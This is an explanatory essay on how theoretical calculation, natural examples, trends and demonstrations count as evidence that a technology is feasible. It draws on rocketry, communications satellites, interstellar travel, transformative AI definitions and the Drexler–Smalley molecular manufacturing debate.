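# Theoretical argument, demonstration and extrapolation as evidence that a technology is feasible

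## What a claim of feasibility says and what can support it

A feasibility claim is a claim that people could build a particular technology, given stated knowledge, tools, money and time. Engineers, investors and governments often have to judge such claims before anyone has built it. The evidence may be a calculation from known physics, an example from nature, a measured trend or a prototype. These kinds of evidence differ in what they can establish and in how they go wrong.

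A spacecraft that reaches another star within a human lifetime is a convenient example because nobody has built one. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is about 4.4 light years away. A craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light would get there in 44 years, leaving aside the time to speed up and slow down. Each kilogram of the craft would carry about 450 trillion joules of kinetic energy, or 126 gigawatt-hours. That is an enormous amount, but no known law of nature forbids it. What would justify believing that people can build such a craft?

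### Four claims that go by one name

The arithmetic above supports a claim of physical possibility, meaning that the technology is consistent with the laws of nature, whether or not anyone knows how to build it. Philosophers usually define physical possibility relative to a physical theory, so a judgment that something is possible may be wrong if the theory is wrong. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) calls this the received view. The physicist David Deutsch sets a stricter standard in *Constructor Theory* (2012). He calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a device could perform it or on how well the device could keep its ability to do so. A task can meet this standard even if no one has the knowledge or wealth to build the device, but the laws must allow the device to be built from naturally occurring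 materials, not just to keep running once it exists.

A technology is technically feasible if there is a way to build a working version of it with tools that people have or can develop. In *SFBench*, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition for a set of test claims they wrote for DARPA, the US military's research agency. They call a claim feasible if a sufficiently skilled team with appropriate resources could achieve it using *current* knowledge and technology. Because both change, they hold that every judgement of feasibility needs a date.

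The missing ingredient may be an idea rather than a machine. In *Technology and Epistemic Possibility*, the philosopher Isaac Record counts conceptual as well as material means among those that make something possible. He illustrates this with a dispute about the Manhattan Project, whose scientists began to run Monte Carlo calculations, which use random numbers to attack problems too hard to solve directly. The historian Peter Galison holds that only the new electronic computer made this possible. Jon Agar replies that existing ways of computing would have been enough, and that the advance was the method. A starship might likewise need a new engine, or an idea that makes a known engine good enough.

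A technology that is possible in principle is practically feasible only if its cost, reliability and scale are also acceptable. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) describes a clear example of this gap in linear programming, the problem of finding the best allocation of resources under linear constraints. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method guaranteed a solution in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, which is what theorists usually mean by "feasible" computation. But the power was too high for practical use. Karmarkar published a faster method in 1984, and others have since reduced the computation required much further.

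What counts as acceptable also depends on who is asking. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls *practical* a relative term and shows the trade-off with figures for three levels of starship technology.

| Technology | Feasibility | Travel time | Payload | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 100% | Tens of millennia | 1 tonne | Tens of millions of dollars |
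| Advanced (exhaust at 3% of light speed) | 80% | Centuries | 10 to 1,000 tonnes | Tens of billions of dollars |
| "Ultimate" (exhaust at 30% of light speed) | 20% | Decades | 10,000 tonnes | Unknown |

The percentages are rough, round numbers. Still, a claim that interstellar flight is "feasible" could refer to the top row, while the example craft, which arrives within a lifetime, belongs in the bottom row.

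To say that a technology will arrive by a certain date is a further claim. Record's example is a trip to Alpha Centauri by 2020, which he considers physically possible but technologically and economically impossible. The passing of 2020 did not change the physics. A dated prediction depends on funding, competing projects and whether anyone wants the technology enough, so it can fail even when a workable design exists. It also cannot be more probable than the physical possibility and technical feasibility it presupposes.

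So strong evidence that a technology is physically possible can leave every other question about its feasibility open. Part of the reason is that feasibility is harder to prove than infeasibility. Deutsch points out that physics as usually formulated can rule a device out, but cannot show that one is possible until somebody has designed it. Costello and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they set rules for grading explanations. One fatal reason is enough to explain why a claim is infeasible, but an explanation of a feasible claim has to cover every aspect that the expert judges crucial. For the starship, those aspects are the engine, the fuel, the shielding against dust and the electronics that must still work after 44 years, none of which the kinetic-energy calculation covers.

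### The kinds of evidence

A calculation predicts from established theory what a device would do if someone built it. The engineer K. Eric Drexler's "exploratory engineering" applies this method to whole machines that nobody can yet make. A natural existence proof is a case of the capability in nature, as birds were for heavier-than-air flight. A trend is a series of past measurements, which a forecaster extrapolates, or extends beyond the observed range. A proof of concept is a limited demonstration that one key principle or component works, such as a bench test of a new thruster. In a full-scale demonstration, observers watch the complete device do its whole job.

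Each kind of evidence bears on some of the four claims more than on others. Cosmic rays are an existence proof that matter can travel at a tenth of light speed and far faster, but they are single particles and atomic nuclei, so they don't show how to accelerate a tonne of instruments. A trend in spacecraft speed would bear on the date if it continued. A full-scale flight would settle technical feasibility, but the cost of a second flight would remain uncertain.

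Proofs of concept are the hardest evidence to assess. In *Proof of Concept Research*, the philosopher Steve Elliott writes that the criteria for judging them "remain poorly specified", and he proposes a framework that also covers prototypes and demonstrations made after the fact. In *The logic of proof-of-concept research*, Malaterre and Nghe (2026) single out projectability, the likelihood that a result will carry over to a broader range of contexts. They model it with probabilities, which seems right because a thruster test is valuable almost entirely for what it implies about untested thrusters running for years in space.

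### Artificial general intelligence and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary, so a forecast of AGI means little unless it includes one. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains that AGI refers to what a system can do, while transformative AI refers to the system's effect on the world.

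The second term comes from Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Because the comparison with the industrial revolution leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed test, which a system passes if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
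- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of total world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Transformative AI is mostly a less demanding target than AGI. A system that only sped up a few important sciences might qualify without being anything like AGI. The term is still vague, though. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds it far from obvious what it would mean for AI advances to cause change "comparable to" the industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

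The wording of these conditions affects what evidence could support them. The condition about jobs includes a cost limit, so it is a claim of practical feasibility, and a system that did all the work at a hundred times the human wage would fail it. The condition about driving a transition is a claim about events, which no laboratory demonstration could establish alone. Karnofsky treats the date separately. He argues that such AI is possible in principle, then calls its timing the "thornier" question and gives at least a 10% probability to its arrival within 20 years, with very high uncertainty.

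### Discounting a calculation

Suppose a team calculates that its starship design would work and puts the probability at 99%. How far should an outsider believe it? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the answer for a different problem, the safety of particle colliders. An expert's calculation, they argue, gives the probability of an outcome only on the condition that the argument is sound. The outsider also has to allow for the chance that it is not. With F for "the technology is feasible", their formula becomes:

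P(F) = P(F | sound) × P(sound) + P(F | unsound) × P(unsound)

The upright bar means "given that". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technology has a 0.99 chance of being feasible if the argument is sound and a 0.2 chance if it is unsound, and that the argument has a 0.8 chance of being sound. Then the probability that the technology is feasible is P(F) = 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.832. The last term is there because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

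When the main doubt is whether the argument is sound, making the calculation within it more precise raises the total very little. If the team refines its calculation until the 0.99 becomes 0.9999, the total rises only to 0.84. If outside reviewers instead check the argument and raise the chance that it is sound from 0.8 to 0.9, the total reaches 0.91.

Ord and colleagues split that doubt into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. They give an example of failure for each.

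- Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating.
- The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 understood the theory, but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons where they had predicted 4 to 8.
- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

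Multiplying the probabilities of the three parts gives the chance that the argument is sound. Invented values of 0.98 for the theory, 0.85 for the model given the theory, and 0.96 for the calculations multiply to about 0.80, the figure used above. Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. A 30-step argument with an independent 1% chance of error at each step has about a 26% chance of containing at least one.

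In the collider case, the correction raises the probability instead of lowering it. If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk comes to just over one in a million. The authors add that the adjustment hardly matters for middling probabilities, which is true when flaws are rare. They infer from retractions in biomedical journals that at least 0.1% to 1% of papers have serious flaws. But a published paper is a poor guide to the design of an unbuilt machine, which rests on more assumptions and has not yet been corrected by experiment. A 20% chance of a flaw seems a fair guess for such a design, perhaps a generous one. The formula also applies to arguments that the technology is impossible. Even a proof that F has probability zero leaves some chance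 of F, because the proof may be wrong.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose each has a 0.2 chance of being unsound, and either one, if sound, supports the 0.99 figure. The probability that both are unsound is then 0.04, and P(F) rises to about 0.96. In practice, though, two calculations often share a model, and then they are not independent.

### Weighing a demonstration

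A demonstration is an observed performance by a physical device or running system, offered as evidence of what the technology can do. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives its weight most simply in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(demonstration | feasible) ÷ P(demonstration | not feasible)

The numbers here are again invented. The starting odds that the technology is feasible are 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. Observers would see this performance with probability 0.5 if the technology is feasible and 0.01 if it is not, so the demonstration is 50 times more likely if the technology is feasible. Seeing it raises the odds to 50 to 4, a probability of about 0.93.

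Now suppose that the promoters could easily have staged the performance, so that observers would see it with probability 0.3 even if the technology is not feasible. The ratio falls from 50 to about 1.7, and the probability ends at about 0.29. The audience may see the same performance in both cases. The results differ only because the performance is more likely in the second case to occur without a working technology, whether through a trick, an honest error or a lucky run picked out of many failures.

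An honest proof of concept can have the same weakness. Suppose a thruster would pass its bench test with probability 0.9 if the starship is feasible and 0.6 if it is not, because the thruster can work even when something else defeats the design. Passing then raises the probability that the starship is feasible from 0.2 to only about 0.27, although it is near-conclusive evidence that the thruster works. Failure is also evidence. A failed attempt at the hard-to-fake demonstration would lower the probability to about 0.11.

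The two formulas can also be applied in sequence. Someone who had reached a probability of 0.83 after the calculation would move to above 0.99 after the demonstration that is hard to fake, or to about 0.89 after the one that is easy to stage. This assumes that the figures for the demonstration stay the same once the calculation is known. On this reckoning, calculations and demonstrations both provide evidence of varying strength, and a careful calculation can easily outweigh a weak demonstration. Costello and colleagues also score feasibility by degrees, with experts rating each claim on five levels, from 95% confidence that it is infeasible to 95% confidence that it is feasible.

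How convincing people find a piece of evidence does not determine whether its conclusion is true. An audience that does not know how easily the promoters could have staged the performance will apply the ratio of 50 and arrive at 0.93, while a better-informed audience will arrive at 0.29, although the technology is equally feasible in both cases. People can also make the opposite error and ignore a sound calculation because they cannot check it. Even specialists struggle with this. The materials scientists who wrote the *SFBench* claims often worked on topics so narrow that a colleague from the same subfield could not judge their claims with confidence. They also found it much easier to invent challenging infeasible claims than feasible ones, because a new feasible claim tended either to be obvious or to need experimental evidence before the experts would agree on it. This gives demonstrations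 an advantage in any dispute over who bears the burden of proof, regardless of how much they prove.

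## Calculation from established physics

A calculation can support a claim about a device that nobody can yet build, because the device would obey laws already tested on other things. Conservation of momentum, for example, holds for recoiling guns and colliding billiard balls, and it would hold for a spacecraft too. The calculation can still mislead, because the device may also depend on something the designer did not think to calculate.

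### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, argued that rockets could reach the speeds that space travel requires. A rocket moves forward by throwing mass backward. If a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass dm at speed v relative to itself, conservation of momentum gives the rocket an extra speed of v × dm/m. A kilogram of exhaust therefore adds more speed late in the burn, when the rocket is lighter. Adding up all the small gains gives the rocket equation:

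Δv = v ln(m0/m1)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed, m0 is the rocket's mass at ignition, m1 is its mass after the propellant is used up, and ln is the natural logarithm.

By modern figures, reaching low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 km/s. Orbital speed accounts for 7.8 km/s of that, and the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance during the ascent. Liquid hydrogen burning in liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so the mass ratio m0/m1 has to be e^(9.4/4.4), or nearly 8.5. Propellant then makes up 88% of the rocket's launch mass, which is high but not implausible. With an exhaust speed of 2 km/s, the ratio rises to about 110, leaving 0.9% of the launch mass for the engine, tanks and cargo.

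Forty-one years before the first rocket reached space, Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels could get one there and that gunpowder could not. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, counts this as a success for calculation.

His argument established that neither the laws of motion nor the energy in chemical fuels was an obstacle, and engineers could tell from it which fuels to pursue. They still had to work out how to pump the liquids, keep the engine from melting, steer, and make the tanks light enough. Tank weight matters more than it may seem. The table gives the share of launch mass left for cargo when the structure (tanks, engines and frame) makes up 10% or 12% of each stage's own loaded mass and the stages share the work equally.

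| Exhaust speed | Stages | Cargo, 10% structure | Cargo, 12% structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 km/s | 1 | 2.0% | None: cannot reach orbit |
| 4.4 km/s | 2 | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| 2 km/s | 1 | None: cannot reach orbit | None: cannot reach orbit |
| 2 km/s | 5 | 0.35% | 0.27% |

For a single-stage hydrogen rocket, a small error in the estimated structural weight is enough to change whether the calculation shows that it would work. Nobody in 1903 could have estimated the weight of a large rocket that closely. A two-stage rocket drops the first stage's empty tanks on the way up, and the same error reduces its cargo fraction by less than a percentage point. The same equation can therefore give convincing evidence that one design is feasible and almost none for another.

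As the last row shows, a slow exhaust rules out a single-stage rocket but not a five-stage one. Multistage rockets burning solid fuels better than gunpowder have since put satellites into orbit. Tsiolkovsky needed only one workable design to make the case for liquid fuel, but a case against solid fuel would have had to rule out every design, including ones he had not considered.

### Clarke's relays and the RAND study

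Long-distance radio in 1945 relied on bouncing signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. This was unreliable for telephone calls and useless for television. Arthur C. Clarke (1945) proposed in *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* to put relay stations in orbit instead. His idea relies on satellites taking longer to circle the Earth the higher they are. At about 36,000 km above the equator, a satellite takes one day, so it stays over the same spot on the ground.

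Clarke's 1945 article in the radio magazine Wireless World places three stations above longitudes 30° east, 150° east and 90° west, with radio or light beams between them. Clarke judged that a wide band of frequencies would pass through the atmosphere without much loss. Anyone can check the coverage with geometry. A station in geostationary orbit has about 42% of the Earth's surface in view, and three of them, evenly spaced, cover everything within roughly 72 degrees of the equator.

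Clarke was right that a geostationary satellite was feasible. The first, Syncom 3, was launched in 1964, 19 years after his article. His timing was less accurate. RealClearHistory's *Wireless World* (2018) quotes his 1945 view that radio-controlled rockets could carry scientific instruments into orbit "in a few more years", but the first satellite, Sputnik, came twelve years later. Clarke later wrote in American Heritage that a satellite was first used as a relay in December 1958, when President Eisenhower's Christmas message reached the world from a transmitter in an orbiting Atlas missile. He also wrote there of the "immense engineering effort" that communications satellites had taken since, which he could not have estimated in advance from orbital mechanics.

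Clarke also got one part of the design wrong. He imagined stations with people on board, according to History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts Communication by Geosynchronous Satellites*, but electronics improved and the real satellites needed no crew. This error did not weaken his main claim, because the stations he imagined were harder to build than the satellites engineers eventually needed.

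Seven months after Clarke's article, a team at Project RAND, then part of the Douglas Aircraft Company, finished a far more detailed study, *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946). General Curtis LeMay, who ran research and development for the Army Air Forces, had asked for it after the Navy proposed a joint space programme. According to Project 1947, he wanted a three-week engineering analysis. The team produced 321 pages and concluded that it "now appears feasible to undertake the design of a satellite vehicle", as quoted in a history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

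The RAND engineers worked on much of what Tsiolkovsky had left open, including structural weights, trajectories, stability and landing. The archive catalogue SNAC describes their two designs, a four-stage rocket burning alcohol and a two-stage rocket burning hydrogen, both with liquid oxygen. The rocket equation explains why the alcohol rocket needed more stages, since its exhaust was slower. Because one design burned alcohol, the conclusion didn't depend on whether anyone could learn to handle liquid hydrogen in bulk.

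The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit more than eleven years later. That confirms that a satellite was feasible, but we can learn little from it about whether the Americans could have built one in the late 1940s, because they did not seriously try. A history hosted by The Black Vault traces the satellite proposals through three successive military boards in 1947 alone, and the United States committed to launching a satellite only in 1955. The delay could reflect overconfident engineering, an unwilling customer, or some of both, and we can't determine which from the launch date alone.

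### Drexler's method

K. Eric Drexler tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a discipline with rules. He analysed molecular machinery in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and then in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). An appendix to the book describes the method, calling it "theoretical applied science", his other term for exploratory engineering. The historian W. Patrick McCray notes in *The Once & Future Nano King* (2013) that Tsiolkovsky and other pioneers of spaceflight and computing had worked in much the same way.

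An exploratory engineer designs something to learn what a better-equipped engineer could make, whereas an ordinary engineer designs something to make it. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* quotes an essay in which Drexler uses rockets as an example. Early in the twentieth century, nobody had the skills or the metalworking to build a large space vehicle. But the physics of rocket propulsion was clear, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures fairly well, so those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

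The method allows only well-tested theory. Chris Phoenix quotes Drexler's appendix on this point in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. Like everyone else, Drexler rejects any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics. He also rejects any proposal without adequate support, such as a device that needs a material stronger than any known or described by accepted models, so an unanswered question counts against the design.

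The designer also leaves wide margins. Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering* gives extracts from *Radical Abundance*, a later book in which Drexler contrasts science with engineering. Scientists want precise predictions because they are easy to refute, while engineers want a design that will work even if their figures are somewhat off. The two-stage hydrogen rocket in the table is such a design.

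The designer then claims a lower bound. In the appendix, Drexler says he aims to describe "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". If one design would work and perform at level P, then the best possible design performs at P or better. Drexler need not predict what people will build, and he expects them to do better. Clarke's crewed stations were a lower bound of this sort, though he did not call them one.

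Because any working design will do, the designer can pick the one that is easiest to analyse. A protein engineer, for example, can choose a sequence whose fold is easy to predict, but a scientist studying how a natural protein folds cannot choose its sequence. *Nanosystems* treats prediction and design as separate problems for this reason.

A hypothetical example shows how much this freedom helps. Suppose a machine needs twenty components, and the designer is 70% sure that each will work. If every component has to work as drawn, the chance that the whole machine works is less than 0.1%. If there are three independent ways to make each component, each with a 70% chance of working, at least one will work 97.3% of the time, and the chance for the whole machine rises to 58%. If wide margins also raise the chance for each alternative to 95%, the chance for the whole machine exceeds 99%. These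 figures assume that the alternatives fail independently. Three bearings that rely on the same model of friction might not, because an error in the model could make all three fail.

Drexler thinks that some future capabilities are easier to predict than future science. Predicting the content of a discovery would require making it, but a capability that follows from known laws can be found by design and calculation alone. The computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, excludes wormholes from this method because they rest on physical theory that is too new, and good long-range weather forecasts because they would need a scientific advance that nobody could count on.

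Szabo adds that no new discovery would invalidate the designs, because they use theories that experiments have thoroughly confirmed. That seems too strong. New physics rarely overturns old results where people have tested them, but it can reveal an effect that nobody had included, which could stop a design from working even if the theories behind it still held. Drexler himself claims less than Szabo does. The abstract of his Oxford Martin School lecture, *Exploring a timeless landscape* (2011), offers answers to "a limited yet illuminating range of questions".

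### How far away is it?

The economist Robin Hanson admires Drexler and thinks that *Nanosystems* contains little that is very wrong. But in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he argues that we can know what physical law allows and still know almost nothing about how soon anyone will achieve it, and he warns against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance". Drexler's technical conclusions would be just as true if reaching mature nanotechnology took a few more centuries at the present rate of progress, or millennia at a tenth of that rate. Hanson guessed that the 27 years since Drexler's first book had covered 10 to 30% of the distance, which would leave one to three centuries to go. Drexler often writes as if the change will be sudden, but Hanson finds no argument for this beyond the fact that mature nanotechnology could itself do things quickly.

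Hanson and Drexler agree on the narrow point. The Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* reports Drexler's view that the time needed to reach these technologies "is unknown". Hanson's criticism therefore undermines a conclusion that readers, and sometimes Drexler, have drawn from the method, but not the method itself.

Epoch AI argues in an essay that hardly anyone has worked out how hard it would be to develop nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft, which some claim advanced AI would produce within a few years. It proposes that researchers pick a specific technology, state what AI workers are available and how fast they run, and estimate the time or resources needed to develop it. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found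 that it could double in size within weeks.

The proposal uses human-level AIs as a lower bound, which is meant to avoid the need to model a superintelligence in detail. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. The proposal includes the caveat that the reverse does not follow, because finding that the human-level AIs would probably fail would only show which further abilities would matter.

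The essay answers the charge that the future is too uncertain by arguing that exploratory engineering is easier than forecasting, because it shows a plausible path given enough resources and does not say when anyone will take it. This is in tension with the essay's own third step, which requires an estimate of duration. Fixing the number of workers helps, since it removes the question of who will pay, but it does not determine how many experiments will fail or how long each will take, which Tsiolkovsky could not have calculated from the rocket equation either.

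### A working design with no way to build it

A design may be sound even though nobody can make the tools needed to build it. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci, whose chain drives and ball bearings were workable in theory but never worked in his lifetime. A calculation that a device would work therefore supports its physical possibility and perhaps part of its technical feasibility, which also requires a way to build it.

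Drexler saw this, and in the last chapter of *Nanosystems* he works backwards from the finished molecular factory. At each stage he asks what simpler system could build the next one, until he reaches systems that chemists might attempt now. This backward chain is the same kind of argument as the design, but it is less well supported. The early stages use soft molecules in liquids, whose behavior is harder to calculate than that of the stiff machines at the end. The designer also has less freedom to pick an easy design, because each system has to be able to make the next.

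The stages also cost money. Szabo borrows Tim May's term "product desert" for a gap between present technology and nanotechnology in which no intermediate product would sell. He suggests writing exploratory business plans, with costs and cash flows, to look for a way across it. Rockets had a customer at almost every stage, since armies wanted missiles whether or not anyone went to space. The relay that carried Eisenhower's message was in a converted missile. Without the wars and the arms race, Tsiolkovsky's calculation would still have been correct, but the rockets it described might have been built much later.

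### Failures that nobody calculated

Designers can check only for the failures they think of. A memorandum in the CIA's archives argues that in computer studies of new aircraft and spacecraft, engineers can enter only what they assume from current knowledge, while any complex device will involve complex interactions. Yet it also complains that making inventors prove their device compatible with everything around it discourages innovation.

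The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State used accepted theory and allowed for the steady push of the wind. They did not allow for how wind could feed energy into the twisting of a light, flexible deck, and the bridge collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened. Their arithmetic was correct, and the collapse involved no new law of physics. They also had a long record of earlier bridges to draw on, which designers of a first-of-its-kind device do not have.

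Calculation can also show that a design would not work. In 1960 the physicist Robert Bussard proposed a ramjet starship that would scoop up the thin hydrogen between the stars and burn it in a fusion reactor, so that it would not have to carry its fuel. Later analyses of magnetic scoops found that the scoop would slow the ship more than the engine could speed it up. Drexler's rules would have excluded the ramjet from the start, because nobody knew how to fuse ordinary hydrogen in an engine. That counts in favour of the rules, but the case also shows how easily a proposal grounded in physics can look better than it is until someone sets out to find its flaws.

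Phoenix argues that scientists should look for specific errors in an exploratory design and, if they find none, say "I don't know" and let engineers try. He is right that a vague dismissal is not a refutation. But the flaw in the Tacoma design was an omission, and a reviewer who checked each line of the calculation would have passed it. A general suspicion that something is missing is legitimate evidence even when the critic cannot name what is missing, and it should carry more weight when a design contains more untried interactions. Wide margins protect against errors in the quantities a designer has calculated, but they help much less when the designer has left a quantity out.

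### Which calculations people remember

Epoch AI offers rockets and communications satellites as its two examples of the method working. It concedes that it selected them to illustrate the point, and that the picture "might look far less rosy" if all the failed attempts were visible. It adds that the general record of futurists' forecasts is not so bad, but this is weak support because most of those forecasts were not engineering calculations.

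The selection extends beyond one essay. Drexler and McCray also use Tsiolkovsky as an example, and *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) cites him alongside the computing pioneers Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace as a reason not to dismiss a technology that has gone decades without a working version. If defenses of the method keep citing the same few cases, those cases can show that it sometimes succeeds, but not how often. People who would have found the method unreliable had little reason to record its failures, and a design that nobody tried to build leaves no failure to record. Historians select cases differently. McCray (2012) studies "past futures" that won notoriety, if not success, which leaves out the ones that won neither.

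A fair count of successes and failures would require a list of designs compiled before their results were known, and no such list seems to exist. Much of it would consist of undecided cases. One is Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's plan, described by Epoch AI, to take planets apart and launch self-replicating probes across the reachable universe. Another is Drexler's molecular factory. Rintamaki finds its mathematics sound enough to be interesting but can point to only a handful of relevant experiments.

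## Molecular manufacturing, a calculation without a demonstration

In 2003 the US Congress asked for an official judgement on ideas close to Drexler's molecular factory, and the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, took on the job. Its committee had to weigh a long, detailed calculation supported by almost no experiments, while a Nobel laureate was saying publicly that the machines could never work.

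### The proposal

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid or gas, where they meet at random and join wherever they react most readily. Drexler proposes a method he calls mechanosynthesis, in which each reactive molecule is attached to a mechanical arm that carries it to the exact spot where it should react. A factory of such arms would join small parts into larger ones until it had made a product that was big enough to hold and atomically precise throughout.

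*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes Drexler's drawing of one step in molecular manufacturing. An arm pushes a reactive carbon group against the workpiece, and the carbon at the end bonds to it. A double bond still connects that carbon to the arm. Twisting the arm 90 degrees breaks one part of the double bond and pulling breaks the other, leaving the carbon on the workpiece.

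MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes an arm of a few million atoms, about 100 nanometres (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre) long, with roughly 100 moving parts. Heat makes the tip of such an arm stray, typically by √(k_B T/s), where s is the arm's stiffness, T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. At 0.1 newtons per metre, the tip strays by 0.2 nanometres and could easily hit the wrong atom. Drexler therefore wants stiff materials such as diamond.

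The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a proposed machine that might fit on a desk and would run on electricity and a simple feedstock such as natural gas or propane. According to figures from *Nanosystems* listed in an Open Philanthropy assessment, each device would perform over a million operations a second, and a factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each operation placed one atom, a factory that only just met those figures would need five million billion devices working at once. Nobody could make that many one by one, so the proposal depends on factories that can build more factories.

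### What ribosomes prove

Living cells already contain molecular machines that build other molecular machines. A ribosome reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the RNA specifies. The chain then folds into a protein, and some of these proteins become parts of new ribosomes. Drexler can therefore cite ribosomes as proof that machines this small can do precise work despite heat and quantum uncertainty.

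Ribosomes are much weaker evidence for a diamond factory. A ribosome works in water and joins about 20 kinds of amino acid into a chain, whereas the mechanical arms Drexler proposed would build up a solid in three dimensions. A bacterial ribosome adds at most about 20 amino acids a second and makes a mistake once every few thousand amino acids. The devices in *Nanosystems* would have to be about 50,000 times faster and far more accurate.

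The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) points out that a ribosome also needs other ribosomes to make its proteins, although a bacterial ribosome's 55 or so proteins and its RNA will assemble by themselves in a test tube. The committee thought that engineers could extend what biology does, and gave the example of a rotary motor protein that researchers had redesigned so that adding zinc stopped it and removing zinc restarted it. This broadens the existence proof a little, but the motor is still a protein.

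### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He credited Drexler's first book, *Engines of Creation*, with leading him into nanotechnology. But in his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would never arrive.

In the excerpts that Finney (2001) copied to a mailing list, Smalley argues that how an atom bonds depends on all the atoms around it. A robot placing one atom would therefore have to control the neighbours as well, with a separate manipulator for each. The manipulators' fingers would be made of atoms too, and they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. Smalley calls this the "fat fingers problem". He also describes a "sticky fingers problem", in which the atom would bond to the finger, so the robot often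 could not release it in the right place.

Drexler replied in an open letter that his machines did not have or need such fingers. They would move whole reactive molecules, whose atoms hold each other in place. This is a good answer to the first problem as Smalley stated it. It makes the second a design problem, because the bond to the tool has to break before the new bonds do, as in the twist-and-pull step. Smalley's misreading was partly excusable, though, because Drexler's first book had described assemblers that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that building "atom by atom" was a technically inaccurate popularisation.

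Smalley then argued that a molecule has several atoms to control, so moving molecules would take even more fingers. He added that a machine using something like an enzyme instead would need water, and that no enzyme working in water can make a crystal of silicon, steel or copper. He also asked how the machine would detect errors and replace damaged enzymes.

Drexler answered that the factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would replace the liquid, computers would direct them, and spare parts would compensate for failures. Holding the molecules apart would also prevent most unwanted reactions. As for materials, chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without biology.

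Smalley was wrong to say that enzymes work only in water. The chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that they can work in organic solvents with little or no water, as he explains in The Scientist's *Chemistry*. In a 2004 letter, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the claim about water. The mistake weakens Smalley's argument more than it supports Drexler's, because an enzyme in a solvent is still very different from a diamond tool in a vacuum.

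Smalley's best argument, made in his last letter, was that two molecules can react in many ways, and pushing them together along a few directions gives only partial control over which reaction occurs. Drexler had said that a designer who got the wrong product could choose different reactants, different positions or a different target. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the working combinations were more than "a very, very short list".

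Being free to choose an easy design only partly answers this, because the factory must be able to carry out enough different reactions to build all of its own parts. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had a similar doubt. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him as saying that Drexler made a "careful and clever choice" of system, but that he could not see why the scheme should extend to practically every other material. Moriarty also thought that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of the proposal.

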